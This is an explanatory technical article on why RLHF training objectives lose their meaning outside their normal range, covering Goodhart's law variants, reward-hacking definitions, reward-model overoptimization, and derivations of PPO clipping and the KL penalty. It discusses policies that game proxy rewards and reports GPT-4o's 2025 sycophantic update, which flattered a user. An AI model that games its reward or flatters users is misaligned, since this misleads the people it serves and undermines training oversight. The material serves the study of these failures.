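# Training objectives whose meaning changes outside their normal range

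## What a training objective is taken to mean, and where that holds

A training objective is the quantity that developers train a machine learning model to lower (a loss) or raise (a reward). People usually interpret this number as something meaningful, such as the probability that one answer is better than another, an honest forecast, or a grade. That interpretation holds only under certain conditions, which the designers had in mind when they chose the formula. Training can move a model outside those conditions while the formula stays the same.

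Developers train a reward model, which is a neural network, on human comparisons of answers so that it can give any new answer a score standing in for human preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way to interpret these scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, applying the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to the gap between two answers' scores gives the probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997.

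Researchers can easily check the 0.73 by showing people a few hundred pairs of answers whose scores differ by about 1 and counting how often they pick the higher-scoring one. The 0.9997 is harder to check, because it implies that people would pick the lower-scoring answer only about once in 3,000 comparisons. The reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, learned from about 33,000 prompts. Even if every prompt had supplied a pair with a gap of 8, the dataset would have held only about eleven comparisons in which people preferred the lower-scoring answer. Annotators also make mistakes. If they press the wrong button one time in a hundred, no answer can win more than 99% of its recorded comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of only 4.6.

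The sigmoid turns a score gap of 8 into a probability of 0.9997, however the gap arose. That probability is very unlikely to match a frequency that anyone observed. The gap might come from addition. If answer A scores 4 above B, and B scores 4 above C, then A scores 8 above C, and the 0.9997 is right provided that human preferences really do add up along a single line. Or the gap might come from extrapolation, where the network learned that some feature went with better answers, and the new answer has far more of that feature than any answer the annotators saw.

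### From a loss to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the first stage of training, developers run it over existing text and compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. They adjust the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, and repeat. The text stays the same however much the model changes.

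Training on a reward differs in that the model writes the text that gets scored. Researchers call this model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. In the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert describes it, developers first fine-tune a model on example answers. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, the policy answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can also come from a judge model, a language model prompted to grade outputs, often against a written list of criteria.

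The update depends on the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than the average expected for that prompt. Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt score 4 on average. An answer that scores 6 has an advantage of +2 and becomes more likely, while one that scores 3 has an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely. In symbols, the change in the parameters is proportional to A · ∇ log π(answer | prompt), where A is the advantage and π is the policy.

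Most recipes add a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Developers measure this drift with the KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(policy probability / reference probability). If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each and the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37. The full objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

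### The valid range

The valid range of an objective is the set of models, outputs or scores for which it measures what people take it to measure. For a typical reward model, a score gap of 1 between two answers like those the annotators compared is within this range, but a gap of 8 for an answer unlike any of them probably isn't.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, come closest to formalising this idea. They assume that designers choose a proxy reward (the reward that training optimises, as distinct from the true reward it should track) with some ordinary distribution of behaviour in mind. They therefore define a proxy relative to a base policy. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is some r greater than zero across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations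 and actions that the base policy rarely or never produces. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending with a lower true reward than the base policy achieved.

Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars help regulate the flow around human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under a base policy modelled on human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When they optimised average speed with reinforcement learning, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the base policy's. They found the same pattern in simulated pandemic control, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. But because correlation is an average, a proxy can correlate well with the true reward under the base policy and still be badly wrong about rare cases.

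A policy can leave the valid range by moving away from the data behind the objective. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why a reward model is exposed to this. Let π¹ be the policy that wrote the answers people compared, and πⁱ the policy at some later step of training. Let θ° be the reward-model parameters that best fit human choices on answers from π¹, and θ* those that best fit human choices on answers from πⁱ. Then, since θ* is by definition the best fit for πⁱ,

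loss on πⁱ with θ° ≥ loss on πⁱ with θ*.

The two sides of the inequality are guaranteed to be equal only while πⁱ is still π¹, which typically means the first update. More of the original data would not close the gap, because θ° is already the result of training on an unlimited amount of it. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. If it could, the same parameters would be best for every policy and there would be no gap. This assumption surely holds for real reward models, but the inequality does not measure how much damage results.

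Ackermann and colleagues then tested a correction. They periodically refitted the reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each one by how much more likely the current policy was than the original to write both answers. This produced better final policies than the standard method on a summarization task and a chatbot task. They added no new labels, so the improvement suggests that part of the problem was the range of answers on which the reward model was accurate, rather than the annotators' judgments.

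Scores can also reach the end of their scale. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. Below that limit, measured speed is a fair guide to wind damage, but at the limit a strong wind and a much stronger one produce the same reading. Similarly, when most answers earn a 10 from a judge model that grades from 1 to 10, the scores no longer separate good answers from better ones. This is called saturation, and it can happen even when each answer deserves full marks by the judge's criteria and the policy has written nothing unusual.

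A model's outputs can also change the thing that the objective measures. In another wind example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a planner uses a map of wind speeds to site windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind and make the map wrong. Maier, Maier and David (2025) discuss the machine learning version in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, where they call it performativity and use recommendation systems as the standard case. A recommender learns from what users choose, and its suggestions alter what they choose next. A chat assistant that learns from user ratings could similarly alter those ratings if its habits changed what users expect of an answer. Maier and colleagues leave performativity out of their main argument because they judge the results on it too preliminary.

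### Objectives that were wrong from the start

Optimisation can go badly because the objective was wrong from the start and had no valid range to leave. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a sign error, where a system is trained on the negative of the true reward. Optimisation will certainly make things worse, but that reward was never a reasonable proxy. The practical test is whether the objective ranks ordinary outputs from the starting model well. An objective that ranks them badly needs replacing. If it ranks them well and fails only later in training, the remedies are to limit how far training moves the policy or to collect fresh labels on the outputs the policy now produces.

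*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and shows that this condition is almost impossible to meet. Expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action. If two linear functions do not point in the same direction, some change in policy will raise one and lower the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies, this rules out every proxy except a rescaled copy of the true reward and a constant, which is useless. Since most proxies can be hacked somewhere, what matters is whether training will reach a policy where raising the proxy lowers the true reward.

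A change of environment after training is also a different problem. Maier and colleagues mention image classifiers that learn to associate insects with foliage and then fail on insects photographed against other backgrounds. The optimiser didn't cause that change of background. When an objective is used outside its valid range, the formula stays the same and the world may too, but the optimiser produces unfamiliar inputs as it raises the score. Maier and colleagues suggest treating an objective estimated from a finite sample as misspecified wherever the sample provides no coverage. This is mathematically defensible, but it hides the difference between an objective that needs replacing and one that needs a limit on its use.

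### Extremal Goodhart

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, split this observation into four mechanisms in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise, since the option with the highest measured value usually owes part of its lead to luck. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises the measure by some means other than advancing the goal. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent games the measure. Extremal Goodhart, the mechanism closest to the idea of a valid range, occurs because situations in which the measure is extreme may differ from the ordinary ones in which people saw it track the goal.

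Garrabrant uses height and basketball as an illustration. Taller people tend to play better, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. The post also gives a mathematical model in which a proxy and a goal follow a correlated normal distribution, with every point outside a circle around the centre removed. With a correlation of 0.8 and a circle of radius 5 (figures chosen here for illustration), a point with a proxy value of 3 has a typical goal value of about 2.4. At a proxy value of 4, no goal value inside the circle is above 3. At the maximum proxy value of 5, the only point left has a goal value of 0, which is average. Selection past a certain point therefore undoes the earlier gains, whereas without the circle it would keep improving the goal, though by less than the increase in the proxy.

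Manheim and Garrabrant later divided extremal Goodhart in two. In model insufficiency, the relationship between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but the proxy is an approximation based on a limited region, as a straight line can approximate a short piece of a curve. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary, so even a proxy that fits the observed region perfectly misleads beyond it. The wind gauge is an example of this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models that looks more like model insufficiency. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may infer that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then lengthen its answers past the point where the extra words help.

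*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind often comes with little or no warning. Noise can be estimated from the available data, but a boundary outside that data can't be detected from it.

People disagree about whether extrapolation should count as a case of Goodhart's law. Garrabrant had used sugar as an example: people evolved a taste for it when it was scarce and associated with survival, and now eat too much of it. A reader of the post objected that nothing had hacked the sugar signal, since more sugar really would have helped our ancestors and becomes harmful only at high doses. On this view, extending a curve beyond one's data is an ordinary modelling error, and Goodhart's law should refer to cases where the signal stops tracking the value within the familiar range, as when artificial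 sweeteners provide sweetness without the calories. Garrabrant replied that a mismatch between training and use counts only when it exists because the proxy is large, and the proxy is large because someone is optimising it.

The reader has a point about remedies, since a signal that can be faked has to be replaced with a better one, while a curve that bends has to be measured further along. For training objectives, though, Garrabrant's criterion is more useful. It separates the insects on unusual backgrounds from the answers that grew too long by what caused the move, which one can often find out.

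### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof can show that a failure must follow from stated conditions, and sometimes which condition matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how rare very large discrepancies are. Over-optimising the measure may become useless for the goal (weak Goodhart) or harmful to it (strong Goodhart), and long tails make harm more likely. They assumed that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. No such proof establishes what tail an actual reward model's errors have, and Maier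 and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

Controlled experiments can establish cause because the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, but they usually need a stand-in for the truth. *Scaling Laws* used a "gold" reward model in place of a human and trained a proxy reward model on its judgements. As training optimized the policy against the proxy, the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers expected extremal Goodhart to be the main reason for the fall, but this is an interpretation of the curves that the experiments did not test. The gold model is also a network, and its scores may diverge from the proxy's at different points than human judgements would.

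Measurements of real systems can show where a score stops being informative, though not necessarily why. Lambert describes a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer produced gains on the second. This partly answers Maier and colleagues, since one can sometimes detect the breaking point when training reaches it, even if theory cannot predict it. But two reward models fitted to the same annotators may share their mistakes, in which case both scores would keep rising past that point.

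Reports from practice establish that a behaviour occurred at full scale, in a system that people used. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. It replied with admiration to a user who said they felt like both a god and a prophet. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. The replies that users posted are consistent with two explanations. Annotators may already have preferred flattery in ordinary answers, in which case the objective was wrong from the start. Alternatively, the warmer answers they compared may also have been the better ones, and training then pushed warmth far beyond anything they had seen, so that the objective was used outside its valid range.

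## Derivations: the clipped objective of PPO

Developers rarely optimise the expected reward directly. At each training step they raise a surrogate objective, which they compute from answers that an earlier version of the policy wrote. For language models the usual choice is the clipped objective of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant used to train several recent reasoning models, keeps the clipping and computes the advantages by comparing several answers to the same prompt. People usually take a rise in the surrogate to mean that the expected reward has risen. This inference is reliable only while the policy stays close to the version that wrote the answers, which clipping is meant to ensure.

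### From expected reward to a surrogate

Generating answers is slow, so developers draw a large batch and take several gradient steps on it. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of experiments in which the model wrote 8 answers to each of 64 questions and the optimiser took 4 steps on those 512 answers. After the first step, the policy being trained (π) already differs from the old policy that wrote the answers (μ).

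Importance weighting corrects for the difference. If π would write an answer twice as often as μ did, that answer should count twice. Write J(π) for the expected reward of π, R(y) for the reward of an answer y, and E for an average over answers from the old policy. Then

J(π) = E[ R(y) · π(y)/μ(y) ].

This reweighting is exact as long as μ gives some probability to every answer that π might write. A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight π(y)/μ(y) is the product of the probability ratios r₁, r₂ and so on, one for each token. If an answer has two tokens with ratios 1.2 and 1.5, its weight is 1.8.

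The surrogate replaces this product with a sum:

L(π) = E[ R(y) · Σₜ (rₜ − 1) ].

It estimates the improvement, J(π) − J(μ). For the two-token answer, the sum is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, while the exact weight rises by 0.8. The missing 0.1 is the product of the two changes, 0.2 × 0.5.

At the old policy every ratio is 1, so the surrogate and the true improvement are both zero. Their gradients also match there. By the product rule, a small change in one ratio changes the exact weight by that amount times the product of the other ratios, which is 1 at the old policy. When that product is no longer 1, the surrogate's gradient lacks this factor. *Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (2020) writes the true objective as an infinite series around the old policy. Maximising a truncated version of this series without a constraint is risky, because the approximation gets worse as the two policies separate.

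An invented example shows how far the surrogate can differ from the expected reward. Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 to an answer that includes a warning exactly once, and 0 to any other answer. The model has two places to put the warning and includes it in each independently with probability p, so its expected reward is 2p(1 − p). The old policy has p = 0.25, which gives an expected reward of 0.375. If each inclusion or omission counts as one token, the surrogate is p − 0.25.

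| p under the new policy | Surrogate | True improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.375 |

The surrogate's value for each extra warning is based on the old policy, which left the other place empty three times out of four. At p = 1, both places always have a warning, so every answer fails, but the surrogate is at its maximum.

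### The error term and the improvement bound

Qi and colleagues give the exact difference between the surrogate and the true improvement for a language model:

J(π) − J(μ) = L(π) − Δ, where Δ = E[ R(y) · Σₜ (rₜ − 1)(1 − qₜ) ]

and qₜ is the product of the ratios of all tokens after token t. The derivation changes one ratio at a time. With two tokens, r₁r₂ − 1 = (r₁ − 1)r₂ + (r₂ − 1), and a longer answer gives one such term per token, each multiplied by the later ratios. As Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, the surrogate amounts to setting those later ratios to 1.

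Early tokens can contribute a lot to Δ, while the last token contributes nothing because no tokens follow it. Mao and colleagues derive a bound that weights a shift at token t in proportion to the number of tokens after it, so in a 1,000-token answer a shift at the first token counts about ten times as much as the same shift at token 900.

To limit Δ, one needs a measure of how far the policy has moved. The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability one must move to turn one into the other. Let D be the largest such distance between the next-token distributions of π and μ at any point in any answer, T the maximum number of tokens, and ξ the largest absolute reward. Qi and colleagues prove that

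J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 2ξT(T − 1)D².

The proof bounds the two factors in Δ separately. The average size of rₜ − 1 is twice the total variation distance at that token, so it is at most 2D. The average size of 1 − qₜ is twice the distance between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the answer. That distance grows by at most D per token, so the average size is at most 2(T − t)D. Multiplying the two bounds and summing over all tokens gives the penalty term.

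Clipping in PPO is usually meant to keep each ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Even if every ratio stayed in that range, D could be as large as 0.1. With rewards up to 1 and answers of 1,000 tokens, the penalty term would be 2 × 1,000 × 999 × 0.01 = 19,980. The expected reward can never change by more than 2, so a penalty this large makes the guarantee useless.

The average size of each rₜ − 1 is at most 2D, so the surrogate is at most 2ξTD. The right-hand side can therefore be positive only if D is below 1/(T − 1), which is about 0.001 for 1,000 tokens. The region in which this theorem can guarantee improvement is at least a hundred times narrower than the region the usual interval would allow.

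Qi and colleagues also prove a version that uses the average distance in place of the largest:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 4ξS,

where S is the expected sum of the total variation distances along an answer. With a distance of 0.1 at each of 1,000 tokens, S is 100 and the penalty is 400. They recommend this form for long answers, and it is certainly tighter there. But the surrogate can never exceed 2ξS, for the same reason as before, so the right-hand side is never positive. This version limits how much an update can lose, but it can't certify that any update is an improvement.

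Other attempts have tightened the bound, but not enough to make it useful at ordinary lengths. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider answers of 4,096 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token. The classical bound on the error is then 1,677. Their best bound is 8.2, or 4.1 with some extra assumptions about total variation, but both values are still larger than the whole range of the reward.

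The surrogate may not be badly wrong in practice, because the bound covers the worst case, in which the shifts at all 1,000 tokens compound in the most damaging direction. In the warning example at p = 0.4, D is 0.15 and the bound allows an error of 0.09, while the actual error is 0.045. The gap between the worst case and the typical case is much larger for longer answers. Still, the theorem does not explain why PPO improves a language model when it does.

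### Token ratios in place of a sequence ratio

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, reach the same surrogate from another direction in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. Developers usually give one reward to a whole answer, but algorithms such as GRPO apply a separate weight to each token. They ask when this is legitimate. If each ratio is 1 + δₜ and every δₜ is small, then

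(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)… ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + …

and the token-level gradient approximates the gradient of the true, sequence-level objective.

The approximation can be very inaccurate even when each δₜ is small. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.01, which is well inside PPO's usual interval. To first order, the answer's weight is 1 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 11. The exact weight is 1.01 to the power 1,000, or about 21,000. The first terms the approximation drops, the products of pairs of changes, already add about 50.

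Real answers are less extreme because some ratios rise while others fall. If 500 tokens had a ratio of 1.01 and 500 had 0.99, the exact weight would be 0.95 and the approximation would give 1. The result depends on whether the ratios mostly move in the same direction, which a limit on each token separately does not control. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between the token-level and sequence-level gradients by a quantity proportional to e^D − 1, where D here is the sum of the absolute values of the log ratios. For 1,000 ratios of 1.01, that factor is about 21,000. For the evenly mixed answer it is about 22,000, even though the weight is close to 1, because absolute values do not cancel, so the bound is a poor guide to any particular answer.

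Using the exact sequence weight would avoid the approximation but make the estimate very noisy. In a batch of 512 answers, one with a weight of 21,000 would outweigh the other 511 combined by about 40 to 1 if their weights were near 1. Zheng and colleagues consider the sequence-level gradient usually intractable for this reason. The surrogate has a systematic error, but its estimate does not depend on one or two answers.

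They conclude that developers should keep the two policies close by limiting the number of updates on old answers and by reducing numerical differences between the software that samples answers and the software that trains on them.

### The clipped objective, case by case

In practice developers multiply the ratios by the advantage A instead of the raw reward. Subtracting the average score leaves the expected gradient at the old policy unchanged and makes it less noisy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, then replaced r · A for each token with

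min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise moves it to the nearer end of that interval. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" suggests ε = 0.2, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2.

When the ratio is inside the interval, the two terms are equal and the gradient is the same as without clipping. Outside the interval, the result depends on the sign of the advantage and on whether the ratio is above or below it. The table uses advantages of 1 and −1.

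| Advantage | Ratio | r · A | Clipped term | Objective (the smaller) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Zero |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Zero |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the token's probability |

Once a token's probability has moved past the clipping limit in the direction that improves the objective, the gradient is zero and the objective no longer measures how far the probability has moved. A token from a good answer contributes 1.2 whether it has become 50% more likely or ten times as likely. A token from a bad answer contributes −0.8 whether its probability has halved or fallen to almost nothing.

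The minimum preserves the gradient when the policy has moved the wrong way. If the formula used the clipped term alone, a good token whose ratio had dropped to 0.5 would contribute a constant 0.8, and its own term would provide no gradient to raise the ratio again. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried the version without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

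The remaining difficulty arises when the advantage is negative and the ratio rises, because the formula sets no lower limit on the term. With an advantage of −1, the term is −10 at a ratio of 10 and −100 at a ratio of 100. It is limited only because a probability cannot exceed 1, so a token that the old policy gave a probability of 0.0001 could take the term down to −10,000. The gradient with respect to the token's log probability is r · A, so it is 100 times as large at a ratio of 100 as at a ratio of 1 with the same advantage.

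Whether this is a fault depends on why the ratio rose. If training has made a harmful token far too likely, a strong correction is right. But the token's advantage may be wrong. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) argues that GRPO is more exposed to this error than the original PPO, which trains a second network to estimate advantages token by token. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed proof gets the same negative value as the mistake that ruined it. Numerical differences between the sampling and training software can also make the ratio wrong.

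Developers often cap the ratio when the advantage is negative. *UP* (2026) describes this "dual clip", which uses a second threshold c, and *DCPO* (2025) caps the ratio at 10 for advantages of either sign. Under a dual clip, the gradient is zero once the ratio passes c. This prevents one token from dominating the batch, but it also removes the correction when the token had become too likely.

### Zero gradient does not pull the policy back

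When clipping sets a token's gradient to zero, that token's term in the objective no longer moves its probability further from its value under the old policy. The probability can still change, because the summed gradients of the other tokens in the batch update the same parameters.

The warning example shows this. Relative to the average reward of 0.375, an answer with exactly one warning has an advantage of 0.625 and any other answer has an advantage of −0.375. As p rises from 0.25, the ratio for including the warning reaches 1.2 at p = 0.3, and beyond that point answers with exactly one warning no longer contribute to raising p. But p continues to rise because answers with no warning have a negative advantage, which makes omission less likely until its ratio falls to 0.8 at p = 0.4. The clipped objective peaks there, where the ratio for inclusion is 1.6.

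Clipping still helps a great deal in this case. At p = 0.4 the expected reward is 0.48, up from 0.375, and the developers can then draw a new batch and continue. Maximising the surrogate without clipping would take p to 1 and the expected reward to 0. However, the policy did not stay within the clipping interval.

Wang and colleagues prove that if a token's ratio is already outside the interval and its own gradient is zero, any sufficiently small step still moves the ratio further out when the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that would raise r · A for that token. This can happen because different samples have similar gradients, or because the optimiser uses momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into later ones. At the first step on a new batch, all ratios are 1 (apart from numerical differences), so clipping has no effect and only the learning rate limits how far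 the policy moves. In a simulated robot task with an interval of 0.9 to 1.1, *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports ratios from about 0.007 to 4.5.

Wang and colleagues proposed reversing the slope outside the interval, so that the objective falls as the ratio moves further away. They call this rollback, and unlike ordinary clipping, it pushes the policy back towards the old one.

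The same point applies to the improvement bound. Its penalty depends on the distance between the two policies, and deleting a token's gradient changes neither policy. Li, Liu and colleagues write that masking a token changes the direction of optimisation without restoring the guarantee.

### One ratio as a measure of distance

Even a strict limit on the sampled ratios would not keep the policy in a trust region, the neighbourhood of the old policy in which improving the surrogate is guaranteed to improve the true objective. At each point in an answer, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is half the average of |r − 1| over all the tokens the old policy might have sampled. PPO checks |r − 1| only for the token that was sampled, which Qi and colleagues describe as a noisy single-sample estimate. They use two tokens to show how misleading it can be.

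Suppose training raises the probability of a rare token from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, far outside the interval, but its probability has changed by only 0.0099. Now suppose training lowers the probability of a very common token from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, still inside the interval, but 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens, about 19 times the change for the rare token.

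A token with an old probability of m reaches the edge of the interval when its probability has changed by ε · m. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage that starts at 0.0001 gets no further incentive to increase once it reaches 0.00012. A token that starts at 0.99 can fall to 0.792 before clipping applies, and clipping never limits its increase because the upper edge is 1.188. Clipping therefore slows the learning of rare tokens much more than it restrains large shifts among common ones.

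The sampled token's ratio can also stay inside the interval when the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite, as Wang and colleagues prove. Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new one gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the first token was sampled, its ratio is 1, but the divergence is infinite because the new policy can no longer produce the third token.

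Qi and colleagues conclude that training should limit the total variation distance directly. This is a better measure, but even a small shift can exceed the improvement bound's limit. Raising the rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a shift of 0.0099, about ten times the 0.001 that the bound would permit for a 1,000-token answer. If this happened at every position, the token would go from appearing about once in ten answers to about ten times in each. Their method sets its threshold on total variation at 0.15 or 0.2 per token, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for it either.

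### The case for clipping

Clipping takes little extra computation because it needs only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy sampled, which training computes anyway. Calculating the exact total variation distance requires both policies' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. This would take too much memory, so Qi and colleagues use approximations. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization, imposed an explicit limit on the KL divergence but needed a more complicated optimiser. Schulman and colleagues tried a KL penalty in place of clipping, but clipping did better on their simulated robotics tasks.

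*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* describes the clipped objective as a pessimistic bound. Each term equals r · A minus a penalty, which is the size of the advantage times the distance by which the ratio has passed the edge of the clipping range. The penalty applies only in the two cases with zero gradient and is never negative, so the clipped objective can never exceed the unclipped surrogate. If the advantage is 1, the ratio is 1.5 and the upper edge is 1.2, the penalty is 0.3.

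The clipped objective can, however, exceed the true improvement. It never exceeds the surrogate, but the surrogate may itself be too high. In the warning example at p = 0.3, no ratio has yet left the clipping interval, so the clipped objective and the surrogate both give a gain of 0.05, while the true gain is 0.045.

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that the clipped objective has exactly the same gradient as the unclipped objective with a term β · log π(token) added for each sample. A KL penalty takes this form when estimated from sampled tokens, but an ordinary one uses a single positive β for the whole batch. Here β is −r · A for the samples where clipping removes the gradient and 0 for the rest. The result holds however far the policy has moved, except exactly at the edges of the clipping interval.

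This gives a good reason to prefer clipping to a single penalty. A β large enough to restrain the few tokens that have moved far also restrains the many that have barely moved, whereas clipping leaves those alone. Colletti and Holzinger suggest that this explains why a uniform penalty did worse on the two hardest of their simulated control tasks. But calling clipping a KL penalty is a loose use of the term. The gradient of r · A with respect to the log probability is r · A, so a coefficient of −r · A cancels it without pushing the policy back towards the old one. For a positive advantage, the coefficient is also negative, which no ordinary KL penalty would use.

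*Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022) gives the strongest theoretical defence of clipping. It shows that a policy improves at every update if it maximises its expected advantage minus a "drift" penalty. The penalty can be almost any function that is never negative and is zero, with zero gradient, at the old policy. The amount that clipping subtracts meets these conditions. Leaving the policy unchanged scores zero, so the best policy must score at least zero. Since the penalty is never negative, the new policy's expected advantage is also at least zero. When that holds in every situation, the true reward cannot fall, however far the policy has moved.

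Kuba and colleagues accept that PPO fails to limit the size of its updates, and their result does not depend on such a limit. It does require exact advantages and an exact maximum over all possible policies, including ones that choose separately in every situation. Training a language model with PPO does not meet these conditions, because the model uses the same parameters everywhere and PPO takes only a few gradient steps on a sample of answers. In the warning example, a policy that could choose separately would put the warning in the second place only when it had left it out of the first, and would earn a reward of 1 every time. A policy with the same p in both places can earn at most 0.5 on average.

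## Derivations: the penalty for moving away from a reference model

Clipping starts afresh with each batch, so many small steps can still take the policy far from the reference model. The KL penalty discourages this total drift. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose in RLHF as limiting the harm from reward-model errors by keeping the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on.

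### The objective and its optimum

With π_ref for the reference model, the penalised objective is

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

If the policy could be any distribution at all, the best one would be

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's answers and makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then equals β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*) for any policy π. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π*.

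Suppose the reference model gives two answers, with rewards 1 and 0, a probability of 50% each. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of 73%. This rises to 90% with β = 0.455 and 99.995% with β = 0.1. Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Errors in the reward have the same effect. With β = 0.1, overrating an answer by 0.7 makes it about 1,100 times too likely relative to the others. The penalty therefore protects the policy only if the errors are small compared with β on the answers that the policy comes to favour. The penalty also acts on the policy through a gradient, and the usual way of computing that gradient is wrong when the policy is far from the reference model.

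### Estimating the divergence from samples

Calculating the exact KL divergence over whole answers would require a sum over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from the tokens that the policy sampled. Let w be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. In 2020 John Schulman described three estimators, called k1, k2 and k3. The table applies them to a policy that gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, when the reference model gives each 50%.

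| Estimator | Formula | Value for A (w = 0.56) | Value for B (w = 5) | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log w | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | (log w)²/2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | w − 1 − log w | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

The true divergence is 0.368, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is too low. The formula for k3 adds w − 1 to k1. Because w averages 1 over the policy's samples, this doesn't change the average estimate, but it keeps each estimate from being negative.

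k3 can also be a much less noisy estimate than k1. If the policy had moved only to 60% and 40%, the standard deviation of k3 would be 36 times smaller than that of k1. At 90% and 10%, k3 is slightly noisier than k1. GRPO uses k3 and adds it directly to the loss.

### The right value with the wrong gradient

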